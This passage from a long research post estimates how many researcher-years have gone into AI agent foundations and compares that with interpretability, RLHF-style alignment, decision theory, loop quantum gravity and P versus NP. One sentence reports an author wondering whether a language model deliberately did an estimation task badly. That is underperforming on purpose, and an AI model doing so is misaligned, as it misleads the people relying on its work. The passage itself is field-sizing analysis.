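Changing one input at a time, while holding the others at their central figures, shows where better information would help.

| Input | Change | Narrow count | Middle count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81 | 192 |
| MIRI's undisclosed research, 2018–2020 | Include all 38 researcher-years | 119 | 230 |
| Unpaid work | From the low figures to the high ones | 76–95 | 179–225 |
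| Trainees | From the low figure to everyone at full weight | 81–98 | 188–219 |
| Boundary | Use the next wider count | 192 | 377 |

The choice of boundary affects the total far more than any other factor. The middle count is more than double the narrow one, and the broad count is nearly double the middle one.

Smaller decisions about what to include also change the narrow count. MIRI (2019) reported that around the end of 2018 Abram Demski moved away from classical decision theory and towards a learning-theoretic approach similar to Kosoy's. Kosoy's own work is in the middle count, so a stricter reading could move Demski's time from 2019 to June 2024 there too, which would take 5.5 researcher-years off the narrow count. We kept that time in the narrow count because Demski was also working on trust between agents, one of the core problems. A more generous reading could instead move all of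 Kosoy's group into the narrow count, raising it to 101. One reason to do so is that in 2020 MIRI described infra-Bayesianism as applicable to decision theory, embedded agency and reflection.

How much the middle count should include is just as debatable. In its 2025 review, Arb Research puts agent foundations under "Theory", with two agendas that we left out. One is work on proving that a safety method would work given unlimited resources (5 to 10 FTEs), and the other is research into mathematical explanations of what neural networks do (1 to 10 FTEs). Three years of both at those sizes would add 18 to 60 researcher-years. Both are alignment theory, but mainly about training methods and networks rather than agency.

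MIRI's undisclosed research comes second. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) describes many other programmes that ran alongside the engineering-heavy one and were also kept mostly private, so some of the 38 researcher-years may have gone into those. Soares also described the private research he was most excited about as an attempt to find new foundations for alignable AI without relying on the usual ways of training neural networks, which is another reason to count part of the time.

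MIRI gave no breakdown of staff by programme, so we don't know how much of this time to include. Counting half of it would bring the narrow total to about 100. The private work may also have lasted longer than we assumed. In a comment on MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee described a research push in 2020 and 2021 as "an ambitious, many-person project". If MIRI had kept 20 research staff through 2021, there would be another 16 researcher-years that we might need to count, though some of those staff were already leaving at the end of 2020.

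Unpaid work has the widest range relative to its size, but it is too small to make up most of the total. Even fifteen early amateurs working ten hours a week would add only 14 researcher-years to the narrow count.

Trainees matter even less, unless we count all their time. The estimate of six researcher-years starts in 2021, so it omits MIRI's earlier trainees. In 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each, or 1.9 researcher-years. A summer programme of two and a half weeks had places for 30 people, or another 1.6 researcher-years. The total of 3.5 is nearly as much as the four members of the agent foundations team spent that year.

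But MIRI particularly wanted interns with an engineering background, and many of the summer participants were new to the subject. If we count only four weeks in ten as research, as we did for later trainees, that leaves 1.4 researcher-years. For the highest figures in the table, we assumed that MIRI had the same number of trainees every year from 2015 to 2019 and counted all their time. Those figures are certainly too high, since the summer programme had only 20 places in 2017.

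Whether someone is called a trainee or a researcher is partly a matter of labels. Altair began independent research in 2022, and *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes its stage and scope as roughly those of someone starting a PhD. We count those years in full, as the OECD would count a doctoral student's.

### How many digits to trust

The totals should be rounded to 80, 200 and 400, and even their first digits are uncertain. For example, the true narrow count could easily be 60 or 120. The narrow count could fairly be described as "about a hundred", and the other two as "a few hundred".

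We can be more confident about the order of magnitude. The narrow count can't be as low as 10, because four people working at MIRI from 2018 to 2023 account for 24 researcher-years. The middle count would reach 1,000 only if an average of 37 people had worked full time on the subject every year since 2000. MIRI had one researcher for much of the first decade, and the relevant entries in Arb Research's 2025 review name only 28 people. The broad count could reach 1,000 if it included much more of academic philosophy and economics, but it would then be a poor measure of work on agent foundations.

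### The nearest published figures

There seems to be no published total for agent foundations. The closest is Garrabrant's recollection of the size of MIRI's team, which implies a total half the size of the narrow count and leaves out everyone who worked elsewhere.

For AI safety as a whole, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. The author asked language models for several estimates, mostly based on McAleese's data, then took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum and added a little for relevant work on how neural networks learn. With further research, Claude gave estimates of 4,500 to 12,000 and 5,300 to 8,700, and ChatGPT gave 9,000 to 23,000 and 12,000 to 26,000. The estimates differed mostly because the models used different multipliers to correct for people McAleese had missed or excluded,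 and the author found no clear reason for the difference.

Dividing the middle count by the geometric mean suggests that agent foundations has received about 2% of all work on AI safety. Across the full range of both estimates, the share could be from 0.5% to 9%.

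## How does the total compare with interpretability and RLHF-style alignment?

Agent foundations has far fewer researchers than interpretability, but the gap in accumulated researcher-years is smaller. Interpretability, which studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, had perhaps 300 researchers in 2025. By the end of that year it had accumulated roughly 600 to 1,000 researcher-years, about four to six times the middle estimate for agent foundations. The total for RLHF-style alignment, which uses human or AI feedback to train models toward desired behaviour, could be anywhere from 160 to 2,000 researcher-years. Most of the people who do this work are also making products, so the total depends on whether you include them.

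### How many people worked on interpretability in 2025?

McAleese's 2025 list has ten interpretability organisations with 122 FTEs between them. Anthropic accounts for 40 of these, the start-up Goodfire for 29 and the non-profit Transluce for 15. The list has only eight FTEs at active agent foundations groups, or about one for every 15 in interpretability.

Arb Research's estimates are much higher. Its 2025 review has 14 entries under "white-box safety", its heading for interpretability, and their FTE estimates total between 384 and 934. One entry, on working out the algorithms inside a network piece by piece, has 100 to 200 FTEs, about as many as all ten of McAleese's organisations combined.

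Part of the gap comes from McAleese's decision to give each organisation a single category. He puts Google DeepMind under miscellaneous safety research and OpenAI under the safety of language models, although both have interpretability teams. The same decision inflates the interpretability count at Anthropic, where most of the 13 safety teams that Arb Research names do other work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying AI's effects on society.

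Some of the difference also comes from how the two lists cover universities. McAleese lists only two academic groups under interpretability, led by David Bau and Max Tegmark. Arb Research started from papers instead of organisations, so it also found professors such as Yonatan Belinkov and Martin Wattenberg, whose groups McAleese doesn't list. Arb mentions academic funding in eight of the 14 entries.

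Arb Research's heading is also broader than interpretability. Activation engineering changes a model's internal states to steer its behaviour, which doesn't require fully understanding them. Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Some of the lie detectors use only a model's answers, and the fourth entry compares neural networks with human learning. Without these four entries, the range is 320 to 720 FTEs.

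The total also includes some double counting. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, so one probably repeats the other. Dropping one leaves nine entries and a range of 290 to 660 FTEs. These nine contain 72 names but only 65 different people, with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appearing three times. If the researchers Arb Research doesn't name are repeated as often, the range falls by another tenth, to between 260 and 600. This correction may be unnecessary, because the compilers could already have divided people's time between entries.

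A reasonable central guess for 2025 is 300 FTEs, which is near the bottom of the corrected range but more than twice McAleese's count. The same review gave about 19 FTEs for agent foundations, so the ratio is again about 15 to one.

### The same rule for both fields

We can compare accumulated effort by applying McAleese's assumption of constant staff to both fields, counting up to 2025 or an organisation's closure, whichever came first.

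| Organisation | Field | Years | FTEs | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability | 2021–2025 | 40 | 160 |
| David Bau's group | Interpretability | 2022–2025 | 12 | 36 |
| Timaeus | Interpretability | 2023–2025 | 8 | 16 |
| Max Tegmark's group | Interpretability | 2022–2025 | 5 | 15 |
| Six organisations founded in 2024 | Interpretability | 2024–2025 | 57 | 57 |
| **Total** | **Interpretability** | | **122** | **284** |
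| MIRI | Agent foundations | 2000–2024 | 10 | 240 |
| CORAL | Agent foundations | 2017–2025 | 2 | 16 |
| Dovetail | Agent foundations | 2022–2025 | 5 | 15 |
| Orthogonal | Agent foundations | 2023–2025 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **Agent foundations** | | **8 (without MIRI)** | **273** |

By this rule the two fields are almost equal, although one has 15 times as many people. As in the earlier example of fields A and B, a small field can match a larger one if it started earlier.

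240 of the 273 researcher-years come from the inflated figure for MIRI. Using Garrabrant's figure of 40 instead would reduce the total for agent foundations to 73, and using the year-by-year estimate of 47.5 would reduce it to about 81. Either way, interpretability has about four times as much.

Correcting MIRI alone is unfair, though, because Anthropic's row has the same defects. It makes up 56% of the interpretability total, includes people who work on other things, and assumes that a company founded in 2021 had 40 safety researchers from the start. Suppose that 20 of the 40 do interpretability, and that the team grew in a straight line. Anthropic's contribution is then

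½ × 20 × 4 = 40 researcher-years,

which happens to equal Garrabrant's figure for MIRI. Interpretability drops to 164, a little more than twice the 73 for agent foundations.

The comparison also depends on its end date. The rule subtracts the founding year from 2025, so it leaves out work done during 2025. Agent foundations had a head start of two decades, but interpretability is now 15 times as large. Including 2025 adds 122 researcher-years to interpretability and only eight to agent foundations, which turns a near-tie of 284 to 273 into an interpretability lead of 406 to 281. Another year at the same staffing would make it 528 to 289.

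None of these totals includes the interpretability researchers at organisations that McAleese put in other categories or left out. To include them, we can start from the guess of 300 people in 2025 and work backwards. If a field has *n* people in its latest year and has grown by a factor *g* every year, its accumulated researcher-years are approximately

*n*(1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …) = *n* × *g*/(*g* − 1).

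The organisations in the table grew from 40 people in 2021 to 122 in 2024, or 45% a year. Growth at that rate to 300 people in 2025 would give a total of about 970 researcher-years. Growth was probably faster, since Anthropic's team didn't begin at its present size. If the number of people doubled every year, the total would be 600.

The middle count for agent foundations is 192 researcher-years to the end of 2026, or about 165 without the 28 for 2026 itself. Interpretability would then have had 3.6 to 5.9 times as much work by the end of 2025. The middle count is uncertain (about 120 to 310 by the end of 2026), so the ratio could be as low as two or as high as ten, but even ten is less than the ratio of headcounts.

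### Why there is no clean count of RLHF-style alignment

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and give useful answers. This second stage is called post-training, and it includes RLHF. Because the same methods also improve the product, nobody can tell from a job title how much of a person's year went into alignment.

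Arb Research gives no separate FTE figures for the agendas in this area, and it lists the funder as "most of the industry". Its estimate of more than 500 FTEs for the whole area includes the post-training teams at most companies but may still leave people out. Two related entries, on synthetic training data for alignment and on improving the quality of human feedback, together add another 70 to 200 FTEs.

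A stricter count would include only people whose main job is safety. McAleese's category for the safety of language models comes closest, with 82 FTEs at active organisations. It isn't a good fit because it includes people who study how users get around a model's safeguards and leaves out everyone at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The size of the companies' safety teams provides another limit. McAleese's total of 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI is probably too low. Arb Research lists only "some names" at each company, but it has 17 for OpenAI, where McAleese estimates 15 people in total, and 29 for Google DeepMind, where he estimates 30. A few of the people listed aren't full-time staff (Zico Kolter, for instance, is a professor who sits on OpenAI's board), but a partial list should still be much shorter than McAleese's estimates if they cover everyone.

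The highest count is Olson's 373, out of more than 11,000 employees. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5% of the staff at Anthropic and less than 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Three to five percent of 11,000 is 330 to 550, so Olson's figure is possible, though including a fourth company, xAI, makes it harder to reach because the share there is below 1%. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven researchers when the company had about 400 employees. That was only one of OpenAI's safety teams, so it is weak evidence of how the share has changed.

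Most safety staff don't train models to behave as wanted. Of the 13 teams at Anthropic, three (scalable alignment, character and alignment mitigations) seem from their names to mainly do this training. If the teams were the same size and the other companies divided their staff the same way, about 86 of Olson's 373 people would be doing RLHF-style alignment. This is close to the 82 in McAleese's category, but the match is partly luck because the two figures cover different organisations.

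Counting authors or publications is a poor way to estimate how many people work in each field. Arb Research lists 18 papers and posts on changing a model's behaviour during training from the year to November 2025. If each had five to ten authors and nobody appeared twice, they would have 90 to 180 authors, far fewer than the 500 people thought to do this work. Arb also lists 56 publications under seven entries for agent foundations and related theory, and 202 under 14 entries for interpretability. By publication count, agent foundations would be three times as large as RLHF-style alignment and more than a quarter the size of interpretability. But the lists are selective, and they include forum posts, which theorists write often and post-training teams rarely write.

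For the accumulated total, the starting point is 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. If the number of people doubled every year from then until it reached 500 in 2025, they have spent about 1,000 researcher-years. If it grew in a straight line, the total is

½ × 500 × 8 = 2,000 researcher-years.

The same two calculations for the strict count of about 80 people give 160 and 320.

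| Field | People in 2025 | Researcher-years to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, middle count | 20–30 | About 165 |
| Interpretability | About 300 | 600–970 |
| RLHF-style alignment, safety staff only | About 80 | 160–320 |
| RLHF-style alignment, with post-training teams | 500 or more | 1,000–2,000 |

Under the strict definition, RLHF-style alignment may have received no more dedicated research time than agent foundations. That would surprise most people in AI, since nearly every chatbot depends on RLHF and none depends on agent foundations. But the strict definition leaves out most of the people who made RLHF work. The last row is the better estimate of how much effort it took to make language models follow instructions, while a figure closer to the row above it better estimates how much of that effort was made with the control of much more powerful systems in mind.

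### "Almost nobody", or a few hundred?

AI safety researchers had a similar disagreement in June 2026 about how many people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett started it on 12 June with *PSA*. They had talked to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was working on this problem, and wanted to correct that impression. They first claimed in the title that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called that title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed the claim to people "directly" working on "superintelligent" alignment.

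Their short list of exceptions included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's; "probably" Sequent, a non-profit announced the day before and now called Resolution; parts of Google DeepMind; and some people at universities or working alone. They counted most other safety researchers as doing indirect work, such as measuring what models can do, assessing risks, and finding ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned. They took no position on whether this was a mistake, and noted that neither of them worked on alignment.

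Nguyen and Barnett gave no total, but we can make a rough one. McAleese lists four FTEs at ARC and eight at Timaeus, which merged with another group to form Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, identifies the other group as UK AISI's alignment team, and Arb Research lists 5 to 10 FTEs for its theoretical agenda. Adding the 28 in the middle count for agent foundations gives about 50 people. The merger also shows how quickly headcounts by category go out of date, since McAleese lists Timaeus under interpretability and its people now share an employer with the largest part of MIRI's old agent foundations team.

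The estimate that a few hundred people do direct alignment work comes from a commenter replying to *PSA*, who includes research on supervising AIs that are better than humans at a task, on how training generalises to new situations, on interpretability and on provoking bad behaviour in tests. Most of this research deals with existing systems, but the commenter expects many of the lessons to carry over to more powerful ones. The commenter considers it a stretch to exclude research from the definition just because it may stop working at some level of AI ability, and suggests that the best way to work on alignment may be to build small misaligned models on purpose and study them, which *PSA* would count as indirect.

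A few hundred is low for such a broad definition, since interpretability alone had about 300 people in 2025 by the estimate above. Either that estimate is too high, or the commenter would count only some interpretability research as direct alignment work.

Other critics thought the list was inconsistent. One asked why ARC's speculative form of interpretability should count when research that builds on today's interpretability methods does not, and said that any work with current models seemed to disqualify people. Another pointed out that the list includes some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which two AIs argue and a human judges. Debate is a way of producing rewards for training, so it is unclear why it should count if similar practical methods don't.

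The best defence of a short list came from a commenter who guessed at the reasoning behind it but didn't fully accept it. The commenter suggested that what works on current models may tell us little about superintelligent ones, and that researchers who set out to align current models will be drawn to methods that work only because the models are still weak, since those are the easiest to find. Critics who want to count a few hundred people need to explain why researchers wouldn't be drawn to those methods.

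Much of the dispute arises because people mean two different things by the goal. One is to find methods that work for an AI of any ability. The other is to align the first superintelligent AIs well enough that they can help align their successors. One commenter noted that the second may be much easier, and may be sufficient if those AIs have enough time. Agent foundations has mostly pursued the first goal, while practical work on current models looks far more relevant to the second.

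Commenters in the thread also discussed why so few people work on theory. One recalled that five years earlier many expected human-level AI to require deep insights into intelligence, which would also help to steer it. This commenter said companies had instead reached it with computing power, data and trial and error, so an abstract theory of agents now has no obvious place in the process. Someone at ARC disputed this history, saying many theorists had long believed language models could scale that far. Another commenter conceded that theory without experiments has a poor record, but argued that experiments on a superintelligent AI could be fatal, making theory the less bad option.

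Agent foundations' share of alignment research depends on which work counts as alignment. Its 28 FTEs are more than half of the roughly 50 people on Nguyen and Barnett's list, but only 9% of the total if 300 people do direct alignment work. Including the 500 or more people who do RLHF-style training lowers the share to about 3%.

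## How does the total compare with academic fields of similar ambition?

Agent foundations has had about 190 researcher-years of work by the middle count. Philosophers have spent perhaps 900 on decision theory since 1969, and physicists spent about 1,900 on loop quantum gravity, one approach to uniting quantum theory with gravity, in its first 24 years. These academic totals are rough and based on much poorer records than MIRI's, but they still suggest that agent foundations has had little work for a field with such large aims.

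### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison needs a field that, like agent foundations, has a foundational aim and few experiments, such as decision theory or quantum gravity. People working on foundations may spend years finding out which question to ask, whereas people who build a machine usually know what it should do. Experiments speed up research by quickly showing which ideas are wrong.

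Both fields also have to be counted by the same measure, because different measures can give very different sizes. Jonah Sinick and a co-author at MIRI estimated AI research as a share of computer science and got 8% by membership of professional societies, 10% by publications, 16% by authors and 63% by organisations. When they included neighbouring subjects such as computer vision, AI had 192% as many organisations as all of computer science.

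Using one source for both fields removes part of the error. If a database misses half the authors in each field, the ratio between the two is still right, as Sinick points out. But no source covers both agent foundations and the academic fields. The count for agent foundations includes students and amateurs, while the figures for philosophers below include only regular faculty, which makes philosophy look smaller than it would if it were counted the same way.

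### P versus NP, steam engines and Apollo

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares AI safety with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. The three come from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which places them in that order on a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible. P versus NP, open since 1971, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

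| Effort | Period | Person-years | Multiple of the middle count |
|---|---|---|---|
| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 | 16–31 |
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | 78–156 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | 17,000–19,000 |
| All AI safety | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 | 19–141 |

The author then asked how far each field had got after 3,600 person-years, the amount of work AI safety has had. Steam engine safety reached that total in about 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and physicists knew the main laws of thermodynamics, though at least three quarters of the work remained. Rocketry reached it in 1945, when German V-2 rockets could fly 200 miles and explode. The author judged that AI safety has made less progress than steam engine safety had at that point and more than rocketry had, so its difficulty probably lies between theirs.

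Steam engines and Apollo are poor comparisons for agent foundations because most of their person-years didn't go into research on foundations. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of the steam total. NASA's work from 1958 to 1972 makes up about 97% of the rocketry total.

The theoretical parts are much closer in size to agent foundations. The post gives 500 to 1,200 person-years for the science of thermodynamics from 1820 to 1880, and 250 to 350 for the pioneers of rocketry from 1903 to 1945. They worked out the theory of rocket flight and built the first liquid-fuel rockets in less than twice the person-years of the middle count for agent foundations.

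P versus NP is the best match of the three, and the post connects it with agent foundations. The post argues that alignment belongs in that class only if most current safety work won't help to control superintelligent AI and success requires some abstract advance that few people are pursuing, possibly in a field such as agent foundations, decision theory or infra-Bayesianism. On this view, the relevant effort so far is the few hundred person-years spent on such theory, rather than the thousands spent on AI safety. Agent foundations has had only 3% to 6% as much work as P versus NP, so its failure to produce a finished theory would be little evidence about whether one is possible.

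The author doubts that alignment is like this. Safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions and a lot of painstaking work. The author expects AI safety to resemble air safety more than cryptography. If so, a comparison with P versus NP exaggerates how much depends on a theoretical breakthrough.

### How reliable are these estimates?

Like the total for AI safety, the historical figures come from a language model, in this case Claude.

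Some of the estimates are inconsistent. The entry for boiler inspectors gives an upper limit of 20,000 person-years, but it describes 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which is at least 22,500. For AI safety, Claude estimated 5,000 to 7,500 person-years under McAleese's strict definition of a safety researcher. ChatGPT then used a wider definition, which can't reduce the true total, but its estimate of 3,500 to 7,900 has a lower minimum.

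The two models' researched estimates for AI safety are also far apart. The geometric midpoints are about 6,800 and 7,300 person-years for Claude, and 14,400 and 17,700 for ChatGPT. The author was puzzled enough to wonder whether one model was deliberately doing the task badly.

Some variation between runs is normal. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. Two reports typically shared only one in eight of their named entities, such as people and organisations, and about 1% of their cited web pages. But chance doesn't seem to explain most of the gap on AI safety, because each model's answers were roughly consistent across runs.

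The ranges are probably too narrow as well. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, and requested a range with a 95% chance of containing each true answer. Claude Opus 4.5, which estimated the steam engine total, gave ranges that contained the true answer 43% of the time. GPT-5.2, one of the models used for the AI safety estimate, did so 20% of the time. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and in a small trial web search made the answers worse overall, though it may have helped GPT-5.2.

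Those questions were about survey statistics, not the history of research. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used questions more like these, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the right order of magnitude only about 65% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did no better when asked for a 99% range than for a 90% one. These models were small and are now old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, May 2026) reported that current models were still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

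Hobor and colleagues could correct the ranges by widening them until they contained enough known answers. Nobody can do that for person-years spent on steam engine safety, because no totals are known. The figures are still useful for orders of magnitude. Even if the estimate for P versus NP is five times too high, that problem has had at least three times as much work as agent foundations.

### Philosophical decision theory

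Decision theory allows a better estimate because philosophers have said how many of them specialise in it. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, sent a survey to 7,685 academic philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 completed it. Of these, 48 listed decision theory as an area of specialisation. If decision theorists were as likely to respond as everyone else, the number in the whole group was

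48 × 7,685/1,785 ≈ 207.

Most of them also work on other subjects. Respondents who answered the question listed 2.7 areas each on average, so we can divide each person's research time by 2.7. There seems to be no good figure for how much of their time these philosophers spend on research. Assuming 40%, with the rest going to teaching and administration, gives

207 × 0.4 / 2.7 ≈ 31 FTE.

That is close to the 28 FTE in the middle count for agent foundations in late 2026. The difference is that philosophers have been working on these questions for longer. If their number grew in a straight line from zero in 1969, when Nozick published his paper on Newcomb's problem, they have spent

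½ × 31 × 58 ≈ 900 researcher-years.

A constant 31 FTE would give 1,800 researcher-years. If every decision theorist answered the survey, there were only 7 FTE in 2020, and straight-line growth to that level gives about 200. Even this very low estimate for decision theory is about as large as the middle count for agent foundations. None of these figures includes doctoral students, or the economists and statisticians who also work on decision theory.

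The result is a check on the broad count, which includes a guess of 116 researcher-years for philosophers working on Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. That guess is 13% of the 900 researcher-years, which seems reasonable because decision theorists also study risk, vague probabilities and many other topics. If the true share were 50%, the broad count would rise from 377 to about 710, still just inside its range.

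Logic is a larger subject. In the same survey, 152 philosophers listed logic and the philosophy of logic, which works out at 97 FTE. Philosophers therefore spend as much research time on logic every two years as agent foundations has ever received. Mathematical logic is larger still, but many of its researchers work in mathematics and computer science departments, which the survey didn't cover.

### Loop quantum gravity

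Quantum gravity is perhaps the closest match in ambition. Physicists use quantum mechanics to describe very small things and general relativity to describe gravity, and they want one theory that covers both. Experiments offer little help because the effects are far too small to measure directly. In loop quantum gravity, one approach to such a theory, physicists try to describe space itself in quantum terms.

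According to Rovelli (2010), in *Loop quantum gravity*, the main ideas emerged at a workshop in 1986, and about forty research groups were working on the theory by 2010. Rovelli doesn't say how many people were in each group. If a typical group had four FTE, including students, there were 160 in all. With straight-line growth from 1986, they had spent

½ × 160 × 24 = 1,920 researcher-years,

or ten times the middle count for agent foundations. Two FTE per group would give 960 and eight would give 3,840.

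Extending the same line to 2026 would be a mistake. *Quantum Gravity in 30 Questions* (2022) explains that much of the loop community has moved since 2000 to "spin foam" models, whose exact relation to the original theory is still unclear. About two thirds of the 1,920 researcher-years come after 2000, so a strict count of work on the original theory could be much lower. The "string" label has the same problem, since most former string theorists no longer study strings as such. MIRI's work also changed direction, as Garrabrant described, but we know who was working on what there.

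Quantum gravity as a whole has received far more work than agent foundations. *Strings, loops and others*, a survey from the 1990s, found that about a quarter of the papers in two of the main online archives for theoretical physics were about quantum gravity. String theory was by far the most popular approach, followed by loop quantum gravity.

### What had these fields achieved after 190 researcher-years?

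We can estimate when each field had received as much work as agent foundations has now. For the first three rows of the table, the early date assumes a constant number of researchers, and the late date assumes linear growth. For loop quantum gravity, the dates depend on the size of the groups.

| Field | When it reached 190 researcher-years | Basis of the total | What it had achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
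| Thermodynamics | 1830–1857 | Language model | Carnot's theory of heat engines and, by the late date, the first two laws |
| P versus NP | 1973–1985 | Language model | Proofs that many hard problems are equivalent and, by the late date, that some methods can't settle the question |
| Philosophical decision theory | 1975–1996 | Survey of philosophers | Rival answers to Newcomb's problem and, by the late date, a developed causal decision theory |
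| Loop quantum gravity | 1991–1997 | Number of research groups | An incomplete candidate theory |

Agent foundations doesn't look unusually slow next to these fields. It has produced logical induction and updateless decision theory, but no finished theory of embedded agency. Research on P versus NP and loop quantum gravity also produced important partial results without solving the main problem.

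Thermodynamics is the exception if the late date, 1857, is right, because by then physicists had laws that we still use. If the early date is right, they had little more than Carnot's 1824 essay, which few people had read. Physicists could also test their ideas on real engines and measure heat in the laboratory, so this is the least fair comparison in the table.

More work didn't necessarily complete the theory. An earlier review, also called *Loop Quantum Gravity* and written for the theory's tenth anniversary, described it as well developed but not yet complete. The theory had received about 330 researcher-years of work by then. After 1,920, Rovelli still thought it might be wrong, and as one of its founders he had no reason to understate its success.

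Decision theorists still disagree about Newcomb's problem after roughly 900 researcher-years. *2020 philpapers survey results*, a forum post about the survey, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists would take both prizes and 21% would take only the closed box. Among all philosophers who answered, 39% would take both and 31% only the closed box. The post's author thinks the specialists are badly wrong, a common view among people who work on updateless decision theory. The specialists agree with each other more than philosophers overall do, but that doesn't show that they are right.

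String theory is a more hopeful precedent. It began in the late 1960s as a theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. When a better theory of that force appeared in the early 1970s, a community of several hundred shrank to "only a few diehards", as John Schwarz, one of them, recalls in *Status of Superstring and M-Theory* (2008). In 1974 Schwarz and Joël Scherk, and independently Tamiaki Yoneya, showed that string theory contains gravity. Schwarz's *Introduction to Superstring Theory* describes how results in 1984 and 1985 then persuaded much of the theoretical physics community to take it seriously.

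If "a few" means three to ten people working full time from 1974 to 1984, they spent 30 to 100 researcher-years, about as much as the narrow count for agent foundations. But they could build on the work of an earlier community, which had already spent 750 researcher-years if it grew in a straight line to 300 people over five years. Agent foundations could also draw on older work in logic, probability and economics, but no large community had worked on its particular problems and then left.

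For most fields we can't make even this rough a calculation. *How far are we from the quantum theory of gravity?*, for example, credits twenty years of progress to "an enormous effort by a large number of people", but doesn't give a number. The fields with good histories are mostly the successful ones. If a dozen people had worked on some other foundational problem for 15 years and then given up, they would have spent 180 researcher-years, and we would probably never have heard of them.

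## Is a researcher-year worth the same everywhere?

A researcher-year measures time, and some people get far more done in a year than others. On the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on agent foundations appears, about a tenth of the authors probably write roughly 40% of the posts. Such differences average out among several hundred researchers, but not in a team of four. Correcting for them is hard because experts disagree about what the results are worth.

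### Quality-adjusted researcher-years

In MIRI's study of the size of the AI field, Sinick and a co-author wanted a better measure of research effort than the number of years that have passed. They named three: funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years". A quality-adjusted researcher-year is a year of full-time research multiplied by a weight for how productive the researcher is. The total becomes

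Q = Σₜ Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *t*) × *f*(*i*, *t*).

As before, *f*(*i*, *t*) is the fraction of year *t* that person *i* gives to the field. The weight *w*(*i*, *t*) compares that person with a standard researcher, so someone who achieves twice as much has a weight of 2. The standard has to come from outside the field, because if it were the field's own average, the weights would average 1 and Q would equal the unweighted total N.

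Sinick and the co-author didn't try to weight individual researchers. They warned that their figures, which put AI at roughly 10% of computer science, mostly measured quantity. To check quality, they counted prizes and found that six of 46 Turing Awards (13%) and one of eight Nevanlinna Prizes had gone to AI research. Since AI's share of the prizes was close to its share of the papers, they thought the quality of research might be similar in the two fields. This check wouldn't work for agent foundations, which is too small a field to win several major prizes.

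Citations are available for smaller fields, but people can manipulate them. Some authors cite themselves excessively, and some editors press authors to cite the editor's own journal. In one example from the study, removing self-citations lowers a finance journal's impact factor from 2.731 to 0.748. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

Ignoring quality can also exaggerate a field's growth. The study quotes a summary of work by the historian Derek de Solla Price, who found that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years. His measures of higher-quality science doubled only every 20 years, and those of lower-quality science every ten. At those rates, the higher-quality measures would grow eightfold over 60 years and the lower-quality ones 64-fold.

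### How unequal is the output?

McAleese fitted Lotka's law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, which also gives a rough idea of how much researchers differ in output. In his fit, 80 / X^2.3 authors write X posts each. The exponent is usually about 2, and a higher value means fewer prolific authors.

The formula has no limit on how much one person can write, so the table uses an assumed maximum of one post per person per week, or 26 in six months.

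| Posts per author | Authors | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 37% |
| 2 | 16.2 | 32 | 15% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 19 | 9% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 13 | 6% |
| 5–26 | 7.8 | 70 | 33% |
| Total | 114 | 215 | 100% |

The eight most prolific of the 114 authors write a third of the posts, and the top 11 write 39%. Under Price's law, a rule of thumb that the square root of the number of contributors does half the work, the top 11 would write half. A commenter on McAleese's survey used that rule to suggest that 20 of 400 AI safety researchers might be making half the contributions.

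Without the weekly limit, the formula adds another 100 posts, all of which would be written by, on average, less than one author (0.87). The forum's output therefore depends heavily on whether it has one extraordinarily prolific member. At the time it had John Wentworth, who worked on agent foundations and whom McAleese identified as the outlier at the far right of his chart.

This makes a small team's total output very unpredictable. Authors in the table wrote 1.9 posts on average. If we picked four of them at random, there would be a 25% chance that all four had written only one post each, and a 25% chance that at least one had written five or more. The standard deviation of the team's output would be 64% of its average, compared with 7% for a team of 300.

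These figures probably overstate how much full-time researchers differ. Many people post only once because they spend little time on the subject, and the count of researcher-years already allows for that. MIRI also chose its staff carefully, so they weren't a random sample. But counting posts hides differences in quality. "Logical Induction" took several people many months, and it would count as one item.

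The formula multiplies everything by C, so doubling C must double the number of posts. McAleese concluded from this that a field's output grows in proportion to its size, but the result doesn't show whether a newcomer to a field of ten will be as productive as the people already there. He also cautioned that more posts don't necessarily mean faster progress.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict on MIRI

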